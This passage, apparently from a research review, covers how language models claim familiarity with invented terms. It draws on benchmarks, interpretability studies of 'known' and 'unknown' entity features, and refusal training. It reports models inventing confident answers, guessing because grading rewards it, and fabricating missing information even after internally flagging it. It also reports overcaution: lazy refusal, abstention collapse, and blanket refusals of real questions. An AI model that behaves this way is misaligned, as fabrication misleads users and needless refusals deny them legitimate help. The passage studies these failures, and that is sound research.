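GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, and the 86% rate applies only to the other 43%. About 37% of all its answers were therefore confident and wrong, or about two false answers for every three correct ones. Live in the Future wrongly concludes that GPT-5.5 gives about one and a half false answers for every correct one by dividing 86 by 57, which are percentages of different totals.

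Like a false-alarm rate, this rate covers only cases where the model doesn't have the answer, as is always true with a foil. But these questions are about real things, so a model can know a lot about the subject and still get the detail wrong. We expect a model with a rate of 86% to be at some risk of overclaiming, but only a test with foils could show whether it does.

OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 doesn't show how the model responds to invented terms either. According to thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, the company tested hallucination on real conversations in which users had reported a false answer. This is a sensible way to check whether a new model repeats an old one's failures, but ordinary users seldom ask about things a researcher has made up.

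### How these rates differ from the OCQ's

The benchmarks use the same method as the OCQ, but with many more invented items. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 35% is based on 1,060 invented terms, compared with 30 in the OCQ, so its margin of error is only about three percentage points, at least for terms invented in the same way.

The benchmarks mainly lack a self-rating. In HalluLens and PhantomBench, the tested model usually doesn't report how familiar the foil is, and another model judges from its answer whether it treats the foil as real. The Claude model that placed an invented plant in Mexico and then said it had no other information might have rated its familiarity at 1, while a model that wrote a confident page about the same plant might have chosen 6. HalluLens can count both answers equally as false acceptances, whereas the OCQ's six cutoffs would separate them.

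A model's description of an item could even conflict with its self-rated familiarity. A model might correctly explain "levamisole dermatitis" from the meanings of the two words, then truthfully say that it had never come across the phrase. It might also claim to be familiar with an invented medicine but refuse to describe it. We can't tell how often this happens without asking for both a description and a self-rating.

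The scores also need real items to go with the foils, since a model that answers every question will accept every foil. HalluLens has no real items in this part of the benchmark. PhantomBench does, so one could calculate d′ and a bias index from its data, although Jung and Gonen don't report either. The hits could include wrong answers, though, because a model that invents a false meaning for a rare real term hasn't abstained and would get credit for knowing the term.

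We also have no directly comparable human rates. The students in the 2003 study claimed to know a quarter of the OCQ's foils, but these were different foils, and the students rated them on a familiarity scale that included zero. Six small models averaged 33.4% on questions about meaning and 16.2% on questions about existence. Nobody has measured how many people would try to define "entermolecule chemistry."

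## How a false claim of familiarity arises inside a model

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a language model reads it, and it usually breaks rare words into several pieces. The foil "cholarine" might become "chol", "ar" and "ine". The company name "DEEPSEEK" can reach a model as D, EEP, SEE and K, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A foil is therefore a new combination of pieces that are each familiar to the model.

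The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the activations based on the other tokens the model has processed. By the middle layers, the activations for names the model can recall facts about tend to differ from those for names it can't. The last layers turn the activations into probabilities for the next token, and the answer begins with something like "Cholarine is" or "I'm not".

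A model can falsely claim to know a nonexistent item such as cholarine because it doesn't register the item as unfamiliar, or because it registers this but answers anyway. Researchers have found examples of both by examining activations. Models answer questions they have no information about partly because of how developers train and test them.

### Why pretraining leads to guessing

Kalai and colleagues, three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, argue that pretraining would produce some false statements even if the training text contained none. Their proof compares writing statements with judging them. Suppose we mix valid statements with an equal number of plausible errors and ask which are valid. A language model can do this job, since it gives every statement a probability and we can count the likelier ones as valid. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly,

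error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging

The factor of 2 makes sense in the extreme case where a model can't tell valid statements from errors. It would be wrong half the time when judging statements but nearly all the time when writing them, because there are far more plausible errors than valid statements. The full result subtracts two terms. One is small when errors greatly outnumber valid statements. The other is small when the model is well calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often things occur, and pretraining encourages calibration.

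Birthdays are a good example because no pattern connects a name to a date, and each person has 364 wrong dates. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With a hundred million training examples, the correction terms lower this minimum to about 18%, or less if the model is poorly calibrated. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist has seen many species only once, there are probably many others she hasn't seen at all.

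The theorem doesn't give an error rate for foils, because it averages over questions like those in the training data, which include none about foils such as cholarine. But it helps explain why a pretrained model completes sentences about things it has barely encountered, and foils resemble such things.

The earlier version of the theory, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, also defines truth oddly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that it counts a statement as a fact if the statement appears in the kind of documents the model learns from. Once those documents include the bixonimania hoax, its claims are facts by this definition, and a model that repeats them isn't hallucinating.

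Kalai and colleagues think hallucination is avoidable. A program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never make anything up. But it would be very bad at imitating ordinary text, which is what pretraining rewards. Later training could teach a model to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues also need to explain why models still guess afterward.

### What a guess is worth

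"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucinations persist because most tests reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a model that is 20% sure of its answer has an expected score of 0.2 if it guesses and 0 if it abstains, so guessing is the better strategy however unsure the model is.

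A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose the model is right with probability p and each error costs k points. A guess is then worth p − k(1 − p) on average, while "I don't know" is still worth 0. These are the values of a guess under three grading schemes:

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Errors cost 1 point | Errors cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
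| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the instructions and setting the penalty at t/(1 − t). Guessing then pays only if p is above t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9. (They list a penalty of 2 for 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

A model that can't tell foils from obscure real terms has to treat them alike, so guessing can raise its score even though every guess about a foil is wrong. Suppose that nine in ten of the unfamiliar terms it is asked about are real, and that it correctly guesses the meaning of a fifth of those. Guessing then earns an average of 0.18 points per question, while always abstaining earns only 0.10, even if the grader awards a full point for "I don't know" whenever the term is a foil. With a one-point penalty for errors, guessing earns −0.64, so abstaining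 is better.

A model that has learned to guess may still do so when it is allowed to abstain. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. This is one anecdote about a model from early 2025, but it agrees with the species study, in which models often ignored an explicit "NA" option.

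The argument about grading is theoretical, and it's unclear how closely developers' training follows benchmark scores. The argument also doesn't explain why false acceptance rates in HalluLens varied widely between models, since all major developers compete on similar benchmarks. To explain these differences, we need to know how a particular model processes a particular name.

### Features for known and unknown names

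In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a recognition signal in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and tested the model on facts about each. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

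Ferrando and colleagues then examined the activations at the last token of each name. Activations are hard to read directly because the same numbers help represent many concepts, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Each feature corresponds to a direction in which the activations can move. They compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names.

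Some features were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones, and the best of them showed this pattern across players, films, cities and songs. They were most common in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the main "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". These are near-miss foils like cholarine, so the model can apparently represent a slightly altered name as unknown instead of treating it as the original. However, these are selected examples, and the originals are all famous.

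The next experiment tested whether these features affect the chat model's answers by steering it, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. On 100 questions about unknown entities, boosting the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every time. Boosting the "known" feature made it decline slightly less often, and in one example the model invented details about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

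The "unknown" feature also seems to interfere with recall. Some parts of the model, called attention heads, copy facts about a name to the place where the answer starts. When the researchers boosted this feature, these heads attended less to the name, even if it was a known name.

In one of their experiments, which resembles the OCQ, they asked the model, "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", varying the player's name. Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and boosting either feature shifted its answer only a little. A model can therefore have a fairly good internal signal of what it recognises and still report it poorly when asked. The experiment measured the relative probability of "yes" and "no", so it doesn't give a false-alarm rate, and the wording "Are you sure" may encourage a "yes".

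Most of the "unknown" entities were real but obscure rather than invented, and the features tracked whether the model could recall facts about them. This fits Jung and Gonen's finding that models treat foils much like rare real items.

### Declining by default

A few months later, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced which features influenced which others as the model answered a question. They found that a group of features that lead the model to say it has too little information is active by default. When a question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress this group, so the model answers. The made-up name "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate the known-entity features, and the model declines.

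The researchers got Claude to claim fairly consistently that Michael Batkin plays chess by artificially switching on the "known answer" features. Similar misfires happen without interference. When they asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, presumably because Claude recognised his name, and strongly suppressing them made Claude decline instead.

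Karpathy is a real person, not a foil, but a foil could cause the same error. "Plates of parallax" might resemble "plate tectonics" enough to weakly activate the "known" features, and the model would then have to produce a plausible answer. No one has traced this process for an OCQ foil.

The account is based on a handful of prompts. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that understanding even a short prompt takes a few hours of human work. The researchers also had to push features well beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan. The default of declining to answer may also be specific to chat models. When the researchers gave the same model plain text to continue instead of a conversation, it readily completed a sentence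 about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball".

### Does the model use these features?

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) also found that steering familiarity works, in a model adapted to Polish. When the researchers pushed the model's activations for 42 known entities towards "unfamiliar", it declined to answer 98% of the time. When they pushed its activations for unfamiliar entities towards "familiar", the share of answers that were fluent, invented biographies rose from 27% to 100%.

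But boosting a feature can change a model's answers even if the feature has little to do with how the model usually decides, just as cutting the power to a house turns off a lamp without showing how the lamp is normally turned off. This is a serious concern here because Ferrando and colleagues boosted their features by about twice the overall size of the activations at that layer.

Removing a feature is a better test of whether the model relies on it. When Ferrando and colleagues altered the chat model so that no part of it could write to the "unknown" direction, the model declined to answer much less often. This is good evidence that the direction matters, although changing so many parts of the model at once could have other effects. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) audits the same two Gemma features for this reason, and treats successful steering and ordinary use as separate questions.

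An informal replication, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, gives more reason for caution. It used the pretrained version of Gemma 2 2B and a different kind of feature dictionary, and found 4,697 features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Batkin. Boosting these features to twice their normal strength on the Batkin prompt raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top prediction. At five times normal strength, the predictions became incoherent.

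The post presents this as a hallucination induced through recognition features. However, features specific to Jordan presumably include some that represent basketball, so the boost may have given Batkin some of Jordan's attributes, which wouldn't require a general signal for "known".

The post's control experiments are also evidence against a small, identifiable recognition circuit. Removing all 4,697 features from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, but removing the same number of random features lowered it by about 29. A set of 106 features was active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the made-up names, and removing them had very little effect. Recognition may be spread over thousands of features in this model, or the method may have missed the important ones.

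A model can recognise something and still get the facts about it wrong. In the same post, the model favoured Dubai when asked in Arabic where the Eiffel Tower is.

### Registering a fake and answering anyway

So far, the false claims have come from a model processing an invented name as a familiar one. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* reports false claims from a model whose activations distinguished invented things from real ones. The researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B questions about 50 invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 real ones. From the fifth layer on, a simple classifier using the model's activations separated the two sets perfectly. Yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

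The researchers tried to make the model decline more often by strengthening the signal that the classifier picks up, but adding the average difference between the activations for fake and real items made it decline less often. A second detection signal, which they built from words that typically open cautious or confident answers, helped somewhat, reducing made-up answers to about 40%. They also found a direction that makes the model decline. It is nearly at right angles (about 83 degrees) to the second signal, so moving the activations along one hardly moves them along the other.

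Their analysis of the last layers suggests that the detection signal has little influence because the model's tendency to repeat the name is much stronger. When asked about Norlandia, the model was about 99% certain to continue with "Nor", the start of the name, and deleting the signal left this prediction almost unchanged. For questions about real items, the model was about as certain to start with "The". The detection signal was a small part of the activations there too, so its weakness isn't specific to fake items.

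Tilting the detection direction 15 degrees towards the declining direction worked better. The researchers tested this on the harder set of questions mentioned earlier:

| Questions | Result counted | No steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 with obviously invented names | Declined | 40% | 73% |
| 30 with plausible inventions | Declined | 13% | 60% |
| 25 about well-known real things | Correct | 100% | 100% |
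| 20 about obscure real things | Correct | 100% | 95% |
| 10 about real things that sound invented | Correct | 60% | 60% |

The improvement on plausible inventions is large, and there was only one fewer correct answer on the 55 questions about real things. But the groups are so small that the true rates could easily differ from the measured ones by 15 percentage points or more.

It's also unclear whether the perfect classifier detected only missing knowledge or unusual spelling as well, since names like Norlandia and Pyrithanium look invented. The size of a name's input vector, which is available before the model does any processing, separated fake names from real ones with 83% accuracy. The researchers reply that the classifier's signal also separated obscure real entities from common ones. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a tighter design, replacing the real entity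 in a question with a fictional one of the same type and leaving every other word unchanged. This rules out differences in the rest of the question, but the name itself could still look invented.

*Perfect Detection* amplified a feature for unrecognised names by a factor of up to 50, but the Gemma chat model didn't decline to answer any more often. This seems to conflict with the results of Ferrando and colleagues, who got the same model to decline almost every time by boosting an "unknown" feature. The difference may be due to timing. Ferrando and colleagues' feature is in layer 15 of 26, before the model has finished retrieving facts about the name. The *Perfect Detection* feature is in layer 22, by which point the start of the answer may already be determined. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this is only a guess.

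The Polish-adapted model shows even more clearly that detecting a fake is separate from acting on it. Its familiarity direction ranked a known entity above an unfamiliar one only about 80% of the time, but steering with it changed nearly every answer. In Gemma, steering with a direction that separated the two perfectly changed few answers or made them worse.

Llama 3.2 1B declined all of the questions about fake entities, even though its detection and declining directions were also nearly at right angles. It must do this through some mechanism that these measurements don't capture, so the angle alone doesn't show whether a model will overclaim.

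*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) calls this mismatch a "representation-behaviour gap". *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) tested frontier models on a different task, answering questions that leave out necessary information, and they abstained only 19% to 41% of the time. In the same study, two smaller reasoning models often gave a definite answer even when they had noticed that information was missing. Further training narrowed the gap between noticing and abstaining but didn't close it. These results suggest that the problem isn't limited to tiny models, although the questions aren't foils, since the things they mention needn't be invented.

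Direct evidence about recognition signals still comes mostly from models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024. The leading models of 2026 may handle unfamiliar names differently.

### Where a motive could come in

If a foil activates the "known" features by mistake, we can explain the false claim without supposing that the model has any view of itself. This is close to the memory account of overclaiming, in which people claim to know an item because it feels familiar. The Karpathy example also resembles overclaiming from self-perceived expertise. Claude recognised the name and answered as if it also knew the papers, much as a student who thinks she knows chemistry may assume that she has come across cholarine. But recognising the name would be enough to produce the model's mistake, even without a flattering opinion of its knowledge.

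When a model registers an item as unknown but describes it anyway, its behavior needs a further explanation. The model may be complying with the question, as Jung and Gonen's comparison of questions about an item's meaning and questions about its existence suggests. The wording could outweigh the recognition signal without erasing it, though nobody seems to have measured that signal in the same model under both wordings.

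A learned habit of answering fits the Gemma results better. The model was almost certain to begin its answer about Norlandia in one particular way, and the detection signal was too weak to change that. Right-or-wrong grading could strengthen such a habit. Kalai and colleagues compare this to students bluffing in exams. But a student can bluff for marks without trying to impress the examiner, and a model that has learned which answers score well needs even less motive.

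Self-presentation could still explain some false claims of familiarity. To find it in the activations, researchers would need to identify something that represents how an answer reflects on the model, and then show that it makes false claims more likely. None of these studies looked for that, so the lack of such a finding isn't evidence against self-presentation. Claude's default of declining does count a little against a general urge to appear knowledgeable, at least in that model, because a model with that urge would be unlikely to default to "I don't have enough information".

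The incentive argument doesn't rule out self-presentation either. Rewarding confident answers might teach a model only to produce them, or it might teach the model to play an assistant who knows a great deal. Both would lead to the same paragraph about cholarine, but only the second should also affect what the model says about its own abilities.

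## How refusal training changes the score

A model trained to say that it doesn't know something should claim to know fewer foils. It may have become better at recognising foils, or more reluctant to claim knowledge of any item. The false-alarm rate can be the same in both cases, so researchers also need to check whether the model claims to know fewer real items.

### Caution or better recognition?

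Suppose a model claims 30% of the foils and 93% of the real items, which gives it a d′ of about 2. After refusal training, it claims only 5% of the foils. Its scores now depend on the real items:

| | Foils claimed | Real items claimed | d′ | Bias index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 93% | 2.0 | +0.48 |
| After, if it is only more cautious | 5% | 64% | 2.0 | −0.65 |
| After, if it recognises foils better | 5% | 93% | 3.1 | −0.08 |

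A model that has only become more cautious would reject seven or eight more of the OCQ's foils than before, but it would also stop claiming about 35 real items. The bias index would fall both in this case and if the model rejected more foils while still claiming the same real items, so we need d′ to tell the two changes apart.

Easy real items can make caution look like better recognition. Suppose the model's true d′ is 4 because all the real items are as well known as photon. The same increase in caution would then lower its hit rate from 99.97% to 99.1%, so it would claim to know about 119 of the 120 real items instead of all 120. With the loglinear correction, its measured d′ would rise from about 3.1 to about 3.8, although its true d′ hasn't changed. A fair test of refusal training therefore needs real items obscure enough for the model to miss some of them.

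### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

In refusal training, developers usually ask the model many questions with known answers and pair the ones it gets wrong with an admission of ignorance. They then fine-tune the model on these pairs, along with questions it got right.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, used an early version of this method. They asked a model each question once and sorted the questions by whether it answered correctly. They then added "I am sure" to the training answers for questions it got right and "I am unsure" to those for questions it got wrong.

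In this version, the training examples for the second group contained an answer before "I am unsure". A model that learned the pattern might describe cholarine at length and then add that it was unsure. That response is closer to a low rating on the OCQ than to a 0. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that replaced the answer with an expression of uncertainty, which is closer to abstention.

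Some of the R-Tuning results suggest that the training did more than make models cautious. One measure was average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Raising the threshold for answering wouldn't improve this score, because it takes every threshold into account. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons. But seven of those gains were under three points, and the other three, of 10 to 17 points, all came from the largest model, with 13 billion parameters.

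These comparisons used questions about real things, but Zhang and colleagues found that the ability to decline carried over to datasets outside the training set. Since models treat foils much like rare real items, some of that ability probably carries over to foils too.

Asking each question only once can be misleading, because a model may guess correctly. When Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 chat models on 8,000 trivia questions in *Alignment for Honesty*, they therefore sampled several answers to each question. In their simplest method, they counted a question as known if the share of correct answers reached a chosen cutoff, and trained the model to respond to all other questions with a stock apology. A developer who requires ten correct answers out of ten will presumably get a more cautious model than one who requires three, even if both start with the same model.

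Yang and colleagues measured false refusals with an "over-conservativeness score". It is the share of questions that the model declines after training, out of those it answered correctly before. Their "prudence score" covers questions that the model didn't answer correctly before training and still doesn't, and gives the share that it declines. They combine the two into an honesty score:

honesty = ½ [prudence + (1 − over-conservativeness)]

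If we treat answering a question as a claim to know the answer, the honesty score is half the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, plus a half. It can improve when only the model's threshold for answering changes. For example, a model with a d′ of 2 might answer 99% of the questions it knows and 63% of those it doesn't, for an honesty score of .68. If training makes it more cautious and these rates fall to 84% and 16%, its score rises to .84. But its d′ is still 2, so it is no better at distinguishing what it knows from what it doesn't.

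To calculate over-conservativeness, researchers need the model from before refusal training, which outsiders usually don't have for a commercial chatbot. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) describes the underlying problem that nobody can see whether a model would have correctly answered a question it declined. Outsiders' best substitute is a list of real items, but the model may truly not know some of them.

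### Rewards that set the threshold

Many newer methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes a training reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues proposed the same penalty for tests. The developer sets the model's threshold by choosing λ, since answering has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the model's chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). The paper suggests a λ of 1 for homework help, so that the model answers when it is at least 50% sure, and 100 for medical diagnosis, which raises the threshold to 99%. If a developer trained two copies of a model with these values, we would expect the medical copy to claim far fewer foils because of its larger penalty, so the lower score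 would be weak evidence that it had a humbler view of itself.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstaining gave direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination in several models. We'd expect this if the reward mainly changes how confident a model must be before it answers.

A poorly chosen reward can move the threshold too far. *KARL* (2026) describes "abstention collapse", which can happen when the rewards are fixed at 1, 0 and −1. The training method compares several responses to the same question and reinforces the better ones. Once the model abstains every time, all of its responses get the same reward, so there is no better one to reinforce. A model that always abstains would get a perfect score on a list of foils.

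*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) addresses a similar problem in models that search for information before answering. These models tend towards what the paper calls "lazy refusal", because refusing is easier than searching in several steps. The paper gives a smaller reward for refusing questions that the model can answer correctly more often, and reduces the reward further if the model is refusing too much overall. *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (2025) also discourages false refusals, in a simpler way. The team showed its model pairs of responses to answerable questions and marked the correct answer as better than "I don't know".

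Other results are more encouraging about whether refusal training may improve recognition. According to *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training a model to refuse unanswerable questions was straightforward and didn't harm its performance on other tasks. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a model with 3 billion parameters became better at declining unanswerable questions while still doing well on answerable ones. However, the unanswerable questions in *Abstain-R1* leave out necessary information, which a model can sometimes notice by reading carefully, whereas rejecting cholarine requires some knowledge of which chemicals exist.

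A lower hallucination rate doesn't by itself show which change has occurred. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning lowered the hallucination rate of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 68.7% to 41.9% on short questions, and that models learned to abstain when uncertain. The researchers stopped training if any measure of usefulness fell by more than 10%, so smaller losses were still possible.

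A model can also make fewer false statements by writing less, as *Enhancing Reliability* found for longer answers. A one-sentence description of cholarine, which doesn't exist, would contain fewer errors than a full page, but both would be overclaims.

### How many real questions do models refuse?

HalluLens measures both false claims and false refusals in the same models, so the two can be compared. Besides the questions about foils, Bang and colleagues asked 5,000 short questions based on Wikipedia, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. Another 250 questions required an answer of at least a paragraph, such as a description of the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on Réunion. The models had probably seen Wikipedia in training, so the benchmark counts every refusal on these questions as false.

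Llama 3.1 8B refused 83.09% of the short questions, while GPT-4o refused only 4.13%. We can calculate a rough d′ and bias index by treating an attempt to answer a real question as a hit and an accepted scrambled name as a false alarm. In the last two columns, the first number uses the short questions and the second uses the long ones:

| Model | Short questions refused | Long questions refused | Scrambled names accepted | d′ | Bias index |
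|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 23% | 20% | −0.1 / 1.6 | −0.9 / 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 13% | 41% | 0.2 / 1.3 | −0.1 / 0.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 0.7% | 67% | 0.4 / 2.0 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 9% | 11% | 1.0 / 2.5 | −0.7 / 0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 0.1% | 66% | 1.3 / 2.6 | 1.1 / 1.7 |

GPT-4o accepted about six times as many scrambled names as Llama 3.1 405B. Most of the difference is in the bias index, because GPT-4o tries to answer almost everything. The two models have a similar d′ with either set of real questions, so they are similarly good at telling foils from real items.

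The newer 70B model accepted more foils than the older one but refused far fewer real questions. Its d′ was somewhat higher, but its bias index rose more. The change looks mostly like a lower threshold for claiming knowledge, though the two versions may differ in other ways.

These scores are approximate. Llama 3.1 8B appears unable to tell real items from invented ones with the short questions, but fairly good at it with the long ones. The long questions are closer in form to the questions about foils, but they leave out the most obscure Wikipedia pages. The short ones often ask for a detail that a model might not know even if it recognises the topic. GPT-4o's rate of 0.1% comes from about one refusal in 750 answers, so its second d′ could easily be half a point too high.

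The 83% also overstates how often Llama 3.1 8B withheld a correct answer. Mistral 7B, a model of similar size, attempted 92% of the short questions and got only 17% of the whole set right. Llama attempted far fewer and got 9% right. If Llama could have scored about as well as Mistral, it would have gotten roughly 8 more questions right in every 100, so only about a tenth of its refusals were false refusals in the stricter sense of abstaining when it could have answered. Llama also refused obscure questions more often than easy ones, which suggests that its refusals were partly selective.

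In PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained on foils and on common real concepts. Many models abstained much more on the foils, so they weren't refusing everything. But the three that did best on foils (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more on common concepts. Jung and Gonen conclude that a general tendency to abstain may explain part of these models' success on foils.

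The size of that part is hard to estimate because the paper shows the abstention rates for common concepts only in a graph. Its tables of results for each model cover the foils, so we can't calculate an exact d′ or bias index from them. With exact rates for both kinds of item, we could check whether Llama's lower overall hallucination rate (7.3%, compared with Mistral's 33.9%) reflects better recognition or mainly a stricter threshold.

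### Training that discourages abstention

Some training teaches models to abstain, but training for reasoning can make them abstain less. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, along with questions that do. In one example, someone asks how much medicine to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight.

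In one comparison, two reasoning models abstained less than the ordinary chat models that developers had built them from, by 24% on average, even though reasoning training had made them more accurate on questions with answers. When a problem lacked necessary information, the reasoning models often made it up and used it to solve the problem.

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the source of the change by testing versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Fine-tuning on example responses and then on human preferences mostly improved abstention, though not on questions with missing context. The last stage rewarded the model for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems, and abstention got worse. The researchers suspect that such a clear-cut reward affects how the model handles uncertain questions. This would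 be the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe.

Kirichenko and colleagues also raised one reasoning model's thinking limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. A similar test of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. Similarly, the Gemma model could distinguish fake names from real ones but still answered questions about the fake ones. These results suggest that reasoning training may change how a model responds to its uncertainty more than whether it is uncertain.

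A prompt describing when not to answer made both kinds of model abstain more, without many extra refusals on answerable questions, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying problem. Two researchers measuring overclaiming could therefore get different false-alarm rates from the same model if only one of them told it that it could abstain.

Most AbstentionBench questions don't involve foils, and the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how often a leading model of 2026 would claim to know cholarine. But when a reasoning model and an ordinary one differ in overclaiming, some of the difference probably comes from what developers rewarded.

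### Refusals that say nothing about knowledge

Refusal training for safety can lower the false-alarm rate without teaching the model anything about what it knows. Gemma 2 9B accepted 70% of the invented animals in HalluLens, 77% of the plants and 88% of the bacteria. It accepted none of the medicines, because it refused to discuss medicines at all. Its overall rate was 59%, or 78% with the medicines excluded.

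Stock disclaimers cause a similar problem. A chatbot asked to rate its familiarity with "photon" might reply that, as an AI, it has no personal familiarity with anything. A careless scorer would record a 0, which would make the chatbot look ignorant of real items and modest about foils.

Suppose our model with a d′ of 2 gives this kind of reply to a fifth of the items, chosen at random. If the scorer counts each disclaimer as a 0, the hit rate falls from 93% to about 74% and the false-alarm rate from 30% to 24%. The bias index drops from +0.48 to −0.03 and d′ from 2.0 to about 1.4. The model would seem more modest and less knowledgeable, although its recognition of the items had not changed.

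Automatic scoring can easily mistake a refusal for an admission of ignorance. Yang and colleagues identified admissions of ignorance partly by searching for phrases such as "I'm not able to", which a model might also use in a safety refusal. A language model acting as judge can consider the whole response, but its instructions may still group different kinds of abstention together. Kirichenko and colleagues count a response as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty, adds caveats or points out a problem with the question. That definition is reasonable for measuring whether a model avoids giving a definite answer, but too broad for measuring whether it claims to know an item.

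### A better way to score refusals

A scorer could avoid most of these problems by recording claims, denials, admissions of ignorance and safety refusals separately, for real items as well as foils. Stock disclaimers need their own category too:

| Response | Example | If the item is a foil | If the item is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Cholarine is a disinfectant." | False alarm | Hit, if the description is right |
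| Denial | "There is no such chemical." | Correct rejection | Miss, and a false statement |
| Admission of ignorance | "I don't recognise that name." | Correct rejection | Miss |
| Safety refusal | "I can't discuss chemicals." | Leave out | Leave out |
| Stock disclaimer | "As an AI, I'm not familiar with anything." | Ask again | Ask again |

The OCQ gives a score of 0 both to admitting ignorance of an item and to denying that it exists, but a denial can itself be overconfident. A model that says cholarine doesn't exist is making a confident claim about chemistry, which happens to be right. If it said the same of an obscure real chemical, it would be overestimating its knowledge, but the OCQ would record only a miss. A model that makes many of these false denials isn't modest, even if it claims to know few foils.

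Some responses don't fit neatly into one category. Jung and Gonen distinguish five kinds of abstention. Four of them are expressing uncertainty, suggesting that the user made a typo, asking for more context, and breaking the term into parts to guess at its meaning. Such a guess needn't be a claim of familiarity if the model makes clear that it is guessing. The fifth kind includes the "no particular date" answers mentioned earlier, which a measure of overclaiming should count as claims because they treat the item as real.

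The scorer also has to be accurate, especially when false alarms are rare. The judge in AbstentionBench agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If a judge misclassified 12% of claims and 12% of abstentions, a model that claimed to know 5% of the foils would appear to claim about 16%. Human raters should therefore check a sample of the responses to foils, including some that the judge counted as abstentions.

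Leaving out safety refusals keeps them from counting as modesty, but it also changes which items the score covers. Gemma's 78% covers invented animals, plants and bacteria, but does not measure how Gemma would respond to an invented medicine if it didn't refuse to discuss one. Researchers should report how many items they left out of each category and compare models only on items that none of them refused for safety reasons.

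## Tests that separate a flattering self-image from hallucination

Careful scoring can show how often a model claims to know foils, but not why. If a model rates its familiarity with cholarine at 4, we need further tests to find out whether the rating has anything to do with how the model presents itself.

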